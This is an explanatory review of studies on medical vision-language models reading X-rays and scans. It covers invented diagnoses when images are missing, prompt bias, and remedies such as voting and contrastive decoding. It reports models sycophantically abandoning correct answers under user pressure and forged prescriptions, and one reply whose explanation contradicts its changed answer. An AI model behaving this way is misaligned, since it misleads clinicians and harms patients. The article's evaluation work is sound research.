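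Some of these patterns reflect real differences in risk. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra's data can't show whether the models learned these differences or picked up stereotypes. Even real differences in risk don't justify diagnosing melanoma 94% of the time, since most moles are harmless. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude stopped diagnosing melanoma altogether, so a check that uses only one wording could make Claude look much safer or much more dangerous than it usually is. GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed on a similar test.

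### A diagnosis in one field and a missing image in another

Vohra required the model to answer by filling in a form with separate fields, including one for the reasoning and one for the diagnosis, which it could leave empty. Hospital software often needs this kind of format to copy each item into the right place.

For the older white man's mole, Claude filled in a diagnosis in 94 of 100 answers. In 62 of those, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing. A person reading the reasoning would probably treat these answers as refusals, but a program that copied only the diagnosis would record a suspected melanoma. The form also had a field for whether an image was present, but a program couldn't have used it to catch the error because Claude marked the image as present in all 100 answers.

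GPT-5.4 didn't have this problem in the combination that Vohra examined most closely, the younger Black man's chest X-ray. In 77 answers it gave a diagnosis without acknowledging the missing image, and in the other 23 it left the field empty. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Claude, though, because the required format disabled its reasoning mode, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini used theirs.

### Are these tests fair?

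Vohra falsely told the models that an image was attached, as did Asadi and colleagues when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses. A model has some reason to believe what a user tells it, so the false prompts are an obvious objection to these results. The objection applies less to the figure of more than 60%, because those questions referred to an image without stating that one was attached.

In practice, images sometimes get lost because an upload fails or a program passes on the patient's details without the scan. The request would still mention a scan, because whoever wrote it wouldn't know it was missing. Neither study measured how often this happens, so the number of patients at risk is unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never invented a diagnosis when it got the same false prompt, so it is reasonable to expect other developers to achieve this too.

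The objection doesn't apply when a user attaches a blank image or the wrong one. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, paired questions from ten fields, half of them medical or biological, with the right image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field, or a black rectangle. They give their results as a share of all the pairs, and a quarter of those had the right image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. Dividing by 0.75 gives the share of unsuitable images that each model failed to catch:

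| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that also asks whether the image fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

These models can often tell that an image is unsuitable, but they usually don't mention it unless the prompt asks. The figures in the first column are probably somewhat too high, because the judge checked only for uncertainty and could have counted a correct description of an unsuitable image as an error. Ahmed and colleagues told their judge what each image showed, and the judge didn't count such descriptions as errors. In their test, ten open models still failed on 45% to 88% of unsuitable images.

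The newest commercial models did much better on a simpler test. Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of their medical images with plain grey ones and asked the same yes/no questions. None of the nine models they tested reported a finding on any of the grey images. However, a model would also have passed by answering "absent", even though a grey image gives no evidence about whether a polyp is present.

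### When the right image is there

All these tests measure what models do without a suitable image, so they can't show whether models use one when they are given it. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. A more direct method is to change the image, keep the question the same, and check whether the answer changes.

Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they present as a sign of brittle performance. But the 51.7% score is also good evidence that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had ignored them and kept its original answers, it could have scored at most 16.7%, the share of questions it had originally got wrong.

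Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on open models in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. For each yes/no question, they swapped the X-ray for one from another patient who either matched the first patient on the finding in question or didn't. If only the first patient had a pneumothorax, a model that had correctly answered "yes" should switch to "no".

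Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when shown an image from another patient with a different finding, but it also changed 25.7% when the other patient had the same finding. The difference of 22.7 points measures how much its answers depended on the finding rather than on the change of patient. This difference was 30.9 points for Gemma 4 and 1.4 points for Mistral Small 4, the other two general-purpose models. LLaVA-Med, a model trained for medicine, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image.

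Ordinary accuracy can hide a model's failure to use the image. A language model given only the questions scored 55.3%, ahead of Mistral Small 4 and LLaVA-Med. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat every model that was given the X-rays, because it nearly always answered "yes".

Swapping the whole X-ray also changes the patient's build, the equipment and much else. Gurram and colleagues avoided this by erasing only the lesion and filling the gap with software that generates matching tissue. Because a model might react to signs of editing, they also made a control copy in which they edited a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. Their measure is

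evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images not called positive − share of control images not called positive

A model scores 1 if it reports every intact lesion and no erased ones, and 0 if it always gives the same answer or answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. The nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They were usually right about the original images, but they reported the lesion on 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased.

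Some of these answers may be reasonable, because the software can leave behind part of a lesion or other signs of disease around it. Specialists checked 36 of the erased images and accepted only 20 as successful. On those 20, the nine models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The sample is small and the images are artificial, but imperfect editing probably doesn't explain most of the effect. The models seem to respond partly to the question or to the rest of the image, so a correct "yes" is weaker evidence that a model detected the lesion than its accuracy on ordinary images would suggest.

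## How far does the wording of the request change the reading?

A model may read the same image differently when the question changes. Prompt bias is a change in the reading caused by suggestions, opinions or context in the request rather than by the image.

Wording can change the reading a great deal. In a test of ten models, a confident but false hint cut average accuracy on image questions from 59.5% to 14.6%. Rewording a question without changing its meaning usually does much less harm, and the stronger commercial models handle it fairly well. But when a written report contradicts the image, even these models usually follow the report.

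### Early experiments

Li and Chong, in *Prompt-Induced Bias in Vision Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 200 chest X-rays of children aged 1 to 5, half of whom had pneumonia. The model had to classify each film as pneumonia or normal under four prompts: a neutral one, one that asked about pneumonia, one that mentioned symptoms, and a leading one that suggested the answer. Sensitivity was 0.18 with the neutral prompt and 0.99 with the leading prompt.

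The model hadn't become any better at recognising pneumonia. Its area under the curve for separating sick children from healthy ones was between 0.35 and 0.53 under all four prompts, where 0.5 is chance. If Li and Chong calculated this figure from the model's one-word verdicts, as seems likely, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The specificity with the leading prompt was then at most

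2 × 0.53 − 0.99 = 0.07

so GPT-4 Turbo called at least 93 of the 100 healthy children sick. The model is long out of date, but a study that reported only its sensitivity could have made it look excellent just by asking a leading question.

True information about the patient can raise accuracy. Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (*Revolution or risk?*, 2024) showed 206 images to GPT-4V between October 2023 and January 2024, first with only the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and then with the type of scan and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 29.1%. On angiograms, which are X-ray images of blood vessels, it rose from 11.5% to 61.5%.

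Huppertz and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4V was using these details to interpret the image or basing its diagnosis on them alone. For 47 images that it had diagnosed correctly only when given the details, they kept the details but replaced the image with a normal one of the same kind. GPT-4V recognised only 4 of the 47 normal images as normal. In one of the original cases, it had diagnosed a blood clot in the lungs of a 66-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness and a fast heartbeat. Those symptoms suggest a clot even without a scan.

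The details also turned five correct diagnoses into wrong ones. GPT-4V recognised a dislocated shoulder from the X-ray alone. When the prompt added that the patient was a 58-year-old man with shoulder pain, the model instead diagnosed a pinched tendon, a common cause of shoulder pain at that age.

### False hints in exam questions

Dietrich and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto tested ten newer models with 400 questions in the style of radiology board exams, according to RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*. Half the questions came with an image. Each had one right answer and three wrong ones, and the researchers asked it once neutrally and once with each of three kinds of misleading hint. The models' average accuracy was:

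| Prompt | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| With a confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| With a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| With a prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Accuracy on the image questions fell to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. If the hints had only confused the models, accuracy should not have fallen below 25%, so the hints led the models toward wrong options.

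The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that a model either follows the hint to a wrong answer or answers as well as it normally does. With the expert-sounding statement, the share of image questions on which the models followed the hint would be

1 − 14.6 / 59.5 ≈ 75%

The same calculation gives 25% for the text questions. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that misleading language may override what the model gets from the image. The models were also much less accurate on image questions to begin with, and misleading language probably changes an answer more easily when the model has only weak support for it.

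The researchers tried two kinds of warning. One told the model to identify and ignore misleading cues before answering, which raised accuracy by 15.8 percentage points on image questions and 5.6 on text questions. The other gave an example of a hint that had led to a wrong answer and asked the model to avoid the same mistake, which raised accuracy by 24.9 points on image questions and 4.0 on text questions. Even with the larger gain, accuracy on image questions would be at most about 45%, well below the original 59.5%.

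All the hints were misleading, whereas a confident statement from a radiologist is usually right. The results therefore show how easily a false hint can mislead a model, but not how often this happens in practice. Dietrich points out that a radiologist can accidentally introduce such a hint by including an assumption in the question.

### True and false notes about the same X-ray

A fairer test gives the model both true and false context, because a model that ignored all context would be unaffected by false hints but still read images poorly. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) did this with 240 chest X-rays in *MC-CXR*. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible but wrong one. For a collapsed lung, for example, the wrong finding might be fluid around the lung.

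The radiologist then prepared true and misleading versions of five kinds of context. Three were written: the reason for the scan, the report on an earlier scan, and a draft note on the current film. Their misleading versions replaced the true finding with the wrong one and kept details such as its location and severity. The fourth was an earlier X-ray, either of the same patient or of another patient with the wrong finding. The fifth was an arrow on the film, pointing either to the true finding or somewhere else.

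In May 2026, Lee and colleagues gave these cases to ten models, which had to choose one of 12 findings. Three of the models were commercial:

| Model | Image only | True draft note | Misleading draft note | True earlier report | Misleading earlier report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 10.8% | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 10.4% | 34.2% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 11.7% | 35.0% | 11.2% |

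The true draft note was based on the radiologist's report on the same film, so it largely gave away the answer. GPT-5.5's rise from 30.4% to 70.8% therefore doesn't mean that it read the X-rays better.

The low scores on the image alone are partly due to the list of findings. It includes "pneumonia", "consolidation" and "lung opacity", which can all describe the same white patch, but only one counted as right. The commercial models also ran with minimal reasoning effort and had to answer with a single letter.

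To separate the effect of the context from ordinary mistakes, Lee and colleagues looked only at the cases that a model had got right from the image alone. They calculated two rates:

switch-to-wrong rate = right answers that became wrong / answers that were right from the image alone

context-aligned error rate = new errors that matched the misleading finding / right answers that became wrong

GPT-5.5 had got 73 cases right from the image alone. When the researchers later reran these cases with the misleading draft notes, it got 56 of them wrong, a switch-to-wrong rate of 76.7%. The averages for all ten models were:

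| Misleading context | Switch-to-wrong rate | Context-aligned error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Draft note | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Arrow in the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |
| Another patient's X-ray | 35.7% | 18.0% |

Misleading text and misleading images both caused many errors, but of different kinds. Across all ten models, 74.6% of the new errors after misleading text matched the wrong finding in the text. After misleading images, only 17.6% matched, not far above the 9% expected if a model picked one of the 11 wrong findings at random. The arrows in the images seem to have disrupted the models' answers without steering them towards a particular finding.

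Some of this difference may come from how specific the context was. A draft note names the wrong finding, while an arrow only points to a place. The wrong finding may also be hard to recognise on another patient's X-ray. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they didn't check how recognisable the wrong finding was from the misleading images alone.

The switch-to-wrong rates are also based on few cases, from 20 for Llama 3.2 to 86 for NV-Reason, a model built for chest X-rays. Some of the original right answers must have been lucky guesses, which are easy to change. Llama's accuracy on the image alone was 8.3%, which is what random guessing among 12 findings would produce. However, the gap between text and images hardly changed when Lee and colleagues left out models with accuracy below 20%.

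The models had no option to answer "unsure" either. A careful reader whose own impression conflicted with the draft note might say so and ask for another opinion. In this test, a model had to name one finding even if its reading of the image conflicted with the note, so the results can't show how often it would have pointed out the conflict in a normal conversation.

Lee and colleagues also changed GPT-5.5's instructions. Telling it that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference. Telling it to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed cut the switch-to-wrong rate from 76.7% to 41.1% for draft notes and from 54.8% to 37.0% for earlier reports. But the researchers didn't repeat the test with true notes, so the instruction may also have made GPT-5.5 ignore useful information.

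### How much does the image add to a report?

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying clinical text and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83% of the time. When the text instead came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 17%.

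The researchers also swapped the film and kept the text. They report that this barely mattered, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 82%. But both swaps produce a film and a text that disagree. The researchers appear to have counted the film's diagnosis as correct after swapping the text, and the text's diagnosis as correct after swapping the film. If so, both results show that the models followed the text about 82% of the time.

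GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with the text alone and 67% with the film alone. Adding the film to the text did not improve its accuracy on average. *ModaLens* (2026) found a similar pattern in MedGemma-27B, a Google model trained for medicine. Replacing the X-ray with one from another examination changed 20.94% of its answers when the model had no report, but only 4.26% when it had one.

The best models had much less trouble with irrelevant text than with false reports about the body part in the image. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports on unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. GPT-5 could apparently identify a knee report as irrelevant to the chest.

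### When the user has an opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with 2,122 medical images and 90 prompts that expressed a wrong opinion. The imagined users included a patient who had read something online or heard it from a friend, a medical student quoting a professor, and a doctor who had just treated a similar case.

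The sycophancy rate was the share of answers that matched the user's wrong opinion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the commercial models, at 45.98%, compared with 59.15% for GPT-4.1. Two medical models, LLaVA-Med and Qilin-Med-VL, had rates above 97%.

Some of this agreement would have occurred without the user's opinion. Claude answered 43.3% of the questions wrongly even when the user expressed no opinion. If each question has three wrong options and Claude's errors are spread evenly among them, about 14% of its answers would match the user's wrong opinion by coincidence. The opinion would then account for roughly 32 of the 46 percentage points.

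Yuan and colleagues also kept only prompts that had produced sycophantic answers in early trials. This makes the test good at finding weaknesses, but it probably overstates how often an ordinary opinion would change an answer.

They conclude that models defer more to apparent authority, including overconfident doctors, but this is only partly true of the two commercial models above. GPT-4.1 agreed with 67.11% of the wrong opinions that students attributed to an authority. But both models agreed with wrong opinions from overconfident doctors less often than their own averages, GPT-4.1 at 50.33% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 41.56%.

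Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, measured how often pressure makes a model abandon a right answer. They used seven kinds of pressure, including emotional appeals, claims of expertise and statements that everyone else disagreed. The 16 models changed 55.2% of their right answers on average, with averages of 43.6% for commercial models, 53.3% for general open models and 70.5% for medical models.

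These rates are also inflated, because Xu and colleagues built the test from questions on which pressure had already changed some model's answer. Their models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. Their comparison between types of model is more informative, but it doesn't prove their claim that medical training makes sycophancy worse. The medical models were also less accurate, and pressure may more easily change answers given with low confidence. A better test would compare the same model before and after medical training.

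Xu and colleagues suggest that models agree with users who are wrong because developers train the models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that this program rates highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Dietrich gives a similar explanation for the effect of expert-sounding hints.

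Training on approval is probably only part of the explanation. The user's opinion is part of the text from which the model calculates its answer, so it would have some influence even without that training. A sentence such as "my professor says this is pneumonia" is also good evidence for the diagnosis in most of the text that models learn from, because professors are usually right.

### Pushback with a forged prescription

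In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 400 yes/no questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed up to ten times. In half the conversations, the user also attached a forged prescription with the wrong answer in the "diagnosis" field. When the models weren't told the documents were artificial, they abandoned 80.1% of their right answers, usually the first time the user disagreed.

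The forged prescription had opposite effects on two models from the same family. When the user simply kept insisting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 45.9% of its right answers without the prescription and 89.6% with it. When the user claimed support from specialists, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 77.7% without it and 50.9% with it. The researchers suggest that the prescription led Qwen3-VL-8B to re-examine the image.

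A model can also reject the document in its explanation and still change its answer. On a CT scan that clearly showed both kidneys, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the prescription didn't change what the scan showed, but switched its answer from "yes" to "no" in the same reply. In conversations where it rejected the prescription and kept the right answer, it later switched to the wrong answer 77% of the time. A doctor who read only the explanation could easily miss the change.

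Larger and newer models may resist pressure much better. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on written medical records with five levels of pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score for resisting sycophancy at the first four levels and 0.8 out of 1 at the strongest. This result is encouraging, but the test used only ten records and no images. Dietrich's results suggest that models are much easier to mislead when a question involves an image.

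### Different words with the same meaning

Even a user who avoids leading questions has to choose some wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested nine models on up to 26,850 questions about chest X-rays, each with several rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini checked that they had the same meaning. A typical pair was "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?"

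Rewording the question changed the answer in about 3% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing a medical term with a synonym had the least effect, at 6% to 8%. Changing "Is there X?" to a phrasing such as "Is there any sign of X?" had the most, at 25% to 35%. On 500 questions that Sadanandan and Behzadan chose because many models changed their answers on them, the rate was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

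A model that ignores the image can still answer consistently, so a stable answer isn't necessarily a good sign. Rewording the question changed MedGemma-27B's answer on 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, about half the rate for the smaller MedGemma-4B (18.2%). But MedGemma-27B also gave the same answer 85.0% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B. Some of its consistency therefore probably came from relying on the question rather than the image.

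Rewording a request can change many of a model's answers with little effect on its average accuracy. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on mammograms and found that rewording changed 3% to 38% of their answers about breast density. Yet no model's accuracy on any task rose by more than 1.8 percentage points or fell by more than 5.4, because most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers from models that read microscope slides, without a detectable change in accuracy.

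Researchers often measure consistency with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Restrepo and colleagues asked their normal-or-abnormal question in four styles and measured how well each model's answers agreed across them, using kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When films and texts were mismatched, kappa was 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 0.05 for the open model Janus-Pro. When the reports were irrelevant, it was about 0.95 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro. Neutral rewording is therefore a fairly small problem for these two models, at least on a simple question.

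### Tubes and lines

More detailed tasks can still depend heavily on the prompt. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, March 2026) tested three models on 4,813 chest X-rays from patients with medical tubes and lines. The models had to report which devices were present and whether each was in the right position, which matters because a misplaced breathing or feeding tube can kill a patient.

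On 103 of the films, the researchers compared their standard prompt with one that asked the model to reason step by step and with a very short one. The share of feeding tubes that each model detected varied as follows:

| Model | Lowest of the three prompts | Highest of the three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 24% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 47% | 59% |

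No prompt was best for everything. GPT-4o's sensitivity for breathing tubes was highest with the step-by-step prompt, at 80%, compared with 32% with the short one. But the short prompt raised GPT-4o's sensitivity for a catheter in the artery to the lungs from 40% to 60%, and Gemini's from 20% to 70%. Higher sensitivity may also bring more false alarms, as with the children's X-rays, so these figures alone can't show which prompt is best.

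Some answers changed even when the prompt stayed the same. Güzel and colleagues ran 50 films through each model three times with their standard prompt. For feeding tubes, the average agreement between runs (kappa) was 0.79 for Claude, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-4o. A user who rewords a question and gets a different answer from GPT-4o therefore can't tell whether the wording caused the change. Random variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 24% and 85%, though, because it should largely average out over many films.

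Sometimes an explicit instruction has almost no effect. In one study, researchers told Claude to classify a device as misplaced whenever it was unsure. It still classified nearly all the devices as correctly placed, missing every misplaced breathing and feeding tube and 98% of the misplaced central lines. None of the three models tested could tell correct positions from incorrect ones much better than chance. Two radiologists, both co-authors of the study, did better than all three models in every comparison on 377 of the same films. Better wording probably can't give a model an ability it lacks, though it may bring out one it already has.

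### How much should context count?

Radiologists use context too. Lee and colleagues cite reviews and experiments in which the patient's history affected radiologists' accuracy, confidence and conclusions, and wrong or missing history led to worse readings. A model that gave the same reading whatever the patient's symptoms would ignore useful evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of context should matter:

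odds after the X-ray = odds before the X-ray × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a sign is in patients with the disease than in those without it. Suppose a faint line at the edge of the lung is ten times more common in people with a collapsed lung than in people without one. In a routine check before an operation, where perhaps 1 patient in 1,000 has a collapsed lung, seeing the line raises the chance to only about 1%. In a tall young man with sudden chest pain, the same line raises the chance from perhaps 10% to about 53%.

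The same reasoning makes the models' trust in written reports look less foolish. In the test by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone and 67% from the film alone. If the two kinds of error are independent, then when text and film disagree, the text is right with a probability of

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) ≈ 71%

GPT-5 reads the film so poorly that it would usually do better to follow the text. It did badly in the test because the researchers had made the text wrong every time. Accurate text can make up for much of a model's weakness with images. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study from August 2026 in which expert-written descriptions raised a model's accuracy on chest images from 27% to 76%.

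A model that relies on draft notes is of little use for checking them. Based on the figures in *MC-CXR*, draft notes would raise GPT-5.5's average accuracy as long as fewer than about two thirds of them were wrong. But a hospital would want a second reading mainly to catch wrong notes, and GPT-5.5 was right only 10.8% of the time when the notes were wrong. It would be safer to ask the model to read the image alone first, then give it the notes and ask whether they change anything. Comparing the two answers would at least show the user when the notes had changed the reading.

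Bayes' rule also explains why a leading question should have almost no effect. A user who asks "This is pneumonia, isn't it?" may have a good reason, but the question doesn't include it. A fever, a cough or an earlier scan would be real evidence, and the user can mention these without suggesting a diagnosis. The model may still give them too much weight, as GPT-5.4 did in Vohra's tests when it diagnosed diseases from little more than a patient's age, sex and race.

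## Can software prevent or catch the errors?

Software can prevent some of the errors, but no remedy tested so far removes enough of them for a patient to rely on the answer. Combining several models and steering a model's choice of words both reduce errors. Checking an answer's length or having other models grade it can only flag suspicious answers, and does so unreliably. Training on medical images has produced some of the best results and some of the worst. Of the software that researchers have compared with general-purpose models, only purpose-built systems have much of a track record in clinics.

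### Letting several models vote

Suppose three models check X-rays for a pneumothorax. Each one fabricates a pneumothorax on 20% of the films without one and misses 30% of the real cases, and their errors are independent. If a hospital accepts the finding when at least two models report it, the chance of a fabrication is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Fabrications | Missed cases |
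|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 20% | 30% |
| Any of the three reports it | 49% | 3% |
| At least two report it | 10% | 22% |
| All three report it | 1% | 66% |

The majority vote reduces both kinds of error because each model is right more than half the time. But it increases misses for findings that the models usually miss. The HalluCXR models missed 71.2% of pneumothoraces, and if three models each missed that share independently, a majority vote would miss 80%.

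Wang and Li tried several voting rules with their six models:

| Rule | Absent findings reported | Real findings missed | Reported findings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% | 29% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% | 42% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% | 58% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% | 85% |
| Votes weighted by calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% | 50% |
| Votes weighted by past accuracy on each finding | 5.0% | 51.9% | 60% |

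Their headline result, an 84.8% cut in fabrication, compares the last row with the first. But nobody would normally report every finding that any of six models mentioned. A fairer comparison is with the average single model. Its fabrication rate is the average of the rates for all six thresholds, from "any model" to "all six":

(32.9 + 14.9 + 5.4 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 9.0%

The same calculation gives an omission rate of 55.7%. The best vote therefore cut fabrication by about 44% compared with the average model and missed slightly fewer findings. The improvement is real but much smaller than the headline suggests, and the vote still missed half of the actual findings.

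Weighting the models' votes by calibration gave Gemini 3 Flash 39.5% of the total vote because its calibration error was the lowest, even though it fabricated findings in almost nine out of ten outputs on normal films. The weighted vote missed far fewer findings than the average model but fabricated slightly more.

Voting helps less when models' errors are correlated. Wang and Li measured how often two models failed on the same outputs, using a coefficient that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The coefficient averaged 0.46 and reached 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which both answered "yes" to nearly every yes/no question. If the three models in the example gave a shared answer 46% of the time and independent answers otherwise, the majority vote would falsely report a pneumothorax on about 15% of films instead of 10%.

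Voting also takes several times as much computing as using one model, although Wang and Li found that three of the models did almost as well as all six. They recommend voting only as a filter before a radiologist reads the image.

### Is a long answer a warning sign?

In HalluCXR, answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters and those without one averaged 402. A random answer with an error had a 90.8% chance of being longer than a random one without for InternVL2, and a 78.2% chance for all the models together (areas under the curve, or AUCs, of 0.908 and 0.782). Wang and Li suggest that software could flag long answers for human review, and that the flagging would cost almost nothing.

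Much of the link between answer length and errors comes from the type of question. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 339 characters on yes/no questions, with an error rate of 29.8%, and 2,752 characters on differential diagnoses, with an error rate of 96.5%. A program that measures length may therefore mostly detect which type of question the user asked. Within a single type, the AUC was 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and slightly worse than chance, at 0.449, for yes/no questions.

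The remaining effect may exist only because longer answers contain more statements that can be wrong. If each finding has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer that names two has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one that names ten has about a 40% chance. Comparing the error rate per finding in long and short answers would show whether each finding in a longer answer is also more likely to be wrong, but Wang and Li's length analysis records only whether an output contains an error.

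Flagging answers longer than 745 characters, the best threshold, would catch 68.7% of the answers with errors and wrongly flag 10.7% of the others. Because about 72% of all answers contained an error, almost half of the shorter, unflagged ones would still contain one. A developer could also make a model write shorter answers, which would remove the warning without necessarily removing the errors.

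### Changing how the model picks its words

Contrastive decoding calculates the model's probabilities for the next word (more exactly, token) twice under different conditions and compares the results to adjust the choice. In one version, the model gets the real image and then a distorted copy. Words that it favours equally in both cases probably don't depend on the image's details, so the software makes them less likely.

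Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, use a purpose-built classifier instead. It gives each of 14 chest findings a probability *s*, and the software adds the findings above 50% to the model's instructions. The model then calculates its next word with and without this list, and the software averages the two results:

score(word) = ½ log P(word | image, request) + ½ log P(word | image, request, list)

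This step should reduce omissions. To reduce fabrications, the software also adjusts the score of words that name a finding by

½ × log(*s* / (1 − *s*))

with a cap on the logarithm, so that the classifier can't change a word's odds by more than a factor of about 3.2. Suppose the model is about to write "pneumothorax" with a probability of 40%, but the classifier puts the chance of a pneumothorax at 3%. The word's probability falls to about 17%.

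Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MAIRA-2, a model built to write chest X-ray reports. On one large collection of X-rays, the model's score for correctly mentioning five common findings rose from 16.1 to 27.1 out of 100. It rose from 4.0 to 20.0 on a second collection, but only from 13.5 to 14.8 on a third. General methods, such as the one that uses distorted images, helped much less.

These are large relative gains from a very low starting point. The classifier had also trained on films from the first collection, which may have improved the results on that collection. The model inherits the classifier's gaps. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to questions about X-rays, overall scores rose, but scores fell slightly for questions about location and type, which the 14 findings don't cover well.

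The method needs access to the model's probabilities for every word, so a patient can't use it with ChatGPT, although OpenAI could build something similar. Mall and colleagues say that Harrison.Rad 1.5 uses an in-house technique inspired by contrastive decoding.

### Asking models to mark each other

A user could also ask one chatbot to check another's reading. Hong, Matalia and Toma reported a small test of this in *Algorithms* in March 2026. They deliberately chose an easy brain CT, gave it to five models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick), and then had each model grade all five answers. One model still mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a haemorrhage, and put it on the wrong side of the brain. This mistake could kill a patient, because drugs that dissolve a clot make bleeding worse.

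The grading was inconclusive because the models disagreed about the right answer, differed in strictness and tended to favour their own work. A model that has misread the scan will also mark correct readings as wrong.

A single image can show that a serious error is possible on an easy case, but not how often such errors happen or which model is best. Another scan, or a second run on the same one, could have produced no errors or several. Hong and colleagues also left out a radiologist's reading to avoid producing accuracy figures that companies could quote selectively. Without one, it is hard to tell which reading was right on finer points, such as how recent the stroke was.

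HalluCXR offers a larger check. Gemini graded other models' outputs there with the radiologist's report in hand, which should have made the job much easier. In a sample checked by human annotators, it flagged 171 of the 172 outputs with errors, but also 34 of the 38 without:

(171 / 172) / (34 / 38) ≈ 1.1

A flag was only 1.1 times as likely on a faulty output as on a correct one, so it told the user almost nothing.

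### Does medical training help?

General-purpose models learn mostly from public data, which include few complete hospital scans. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, Neuro-VL, on more than 900,000 brain, head and neck examinations from Michigan Medicine, a US hospital system. It processes whole CT and MRI examinations rather than selected slices.

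Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 models to turn the radiologists' reports into questions and answers for training Neuro-VL. Specialists questioned early versions of the model, and the team changed the training to fix the faults this revealed. The answers depended too much on how questions were worded, so the team trained the model to describe the findings in each scan before answering. It also described types of scan that nobody had supplied, a kind of mirage, so they had it begin by listing the scans it had received. To stop it from agreeing with false assumptions, they paired questions about one patient with another patient's scan and trained it to point out what didn't fit.

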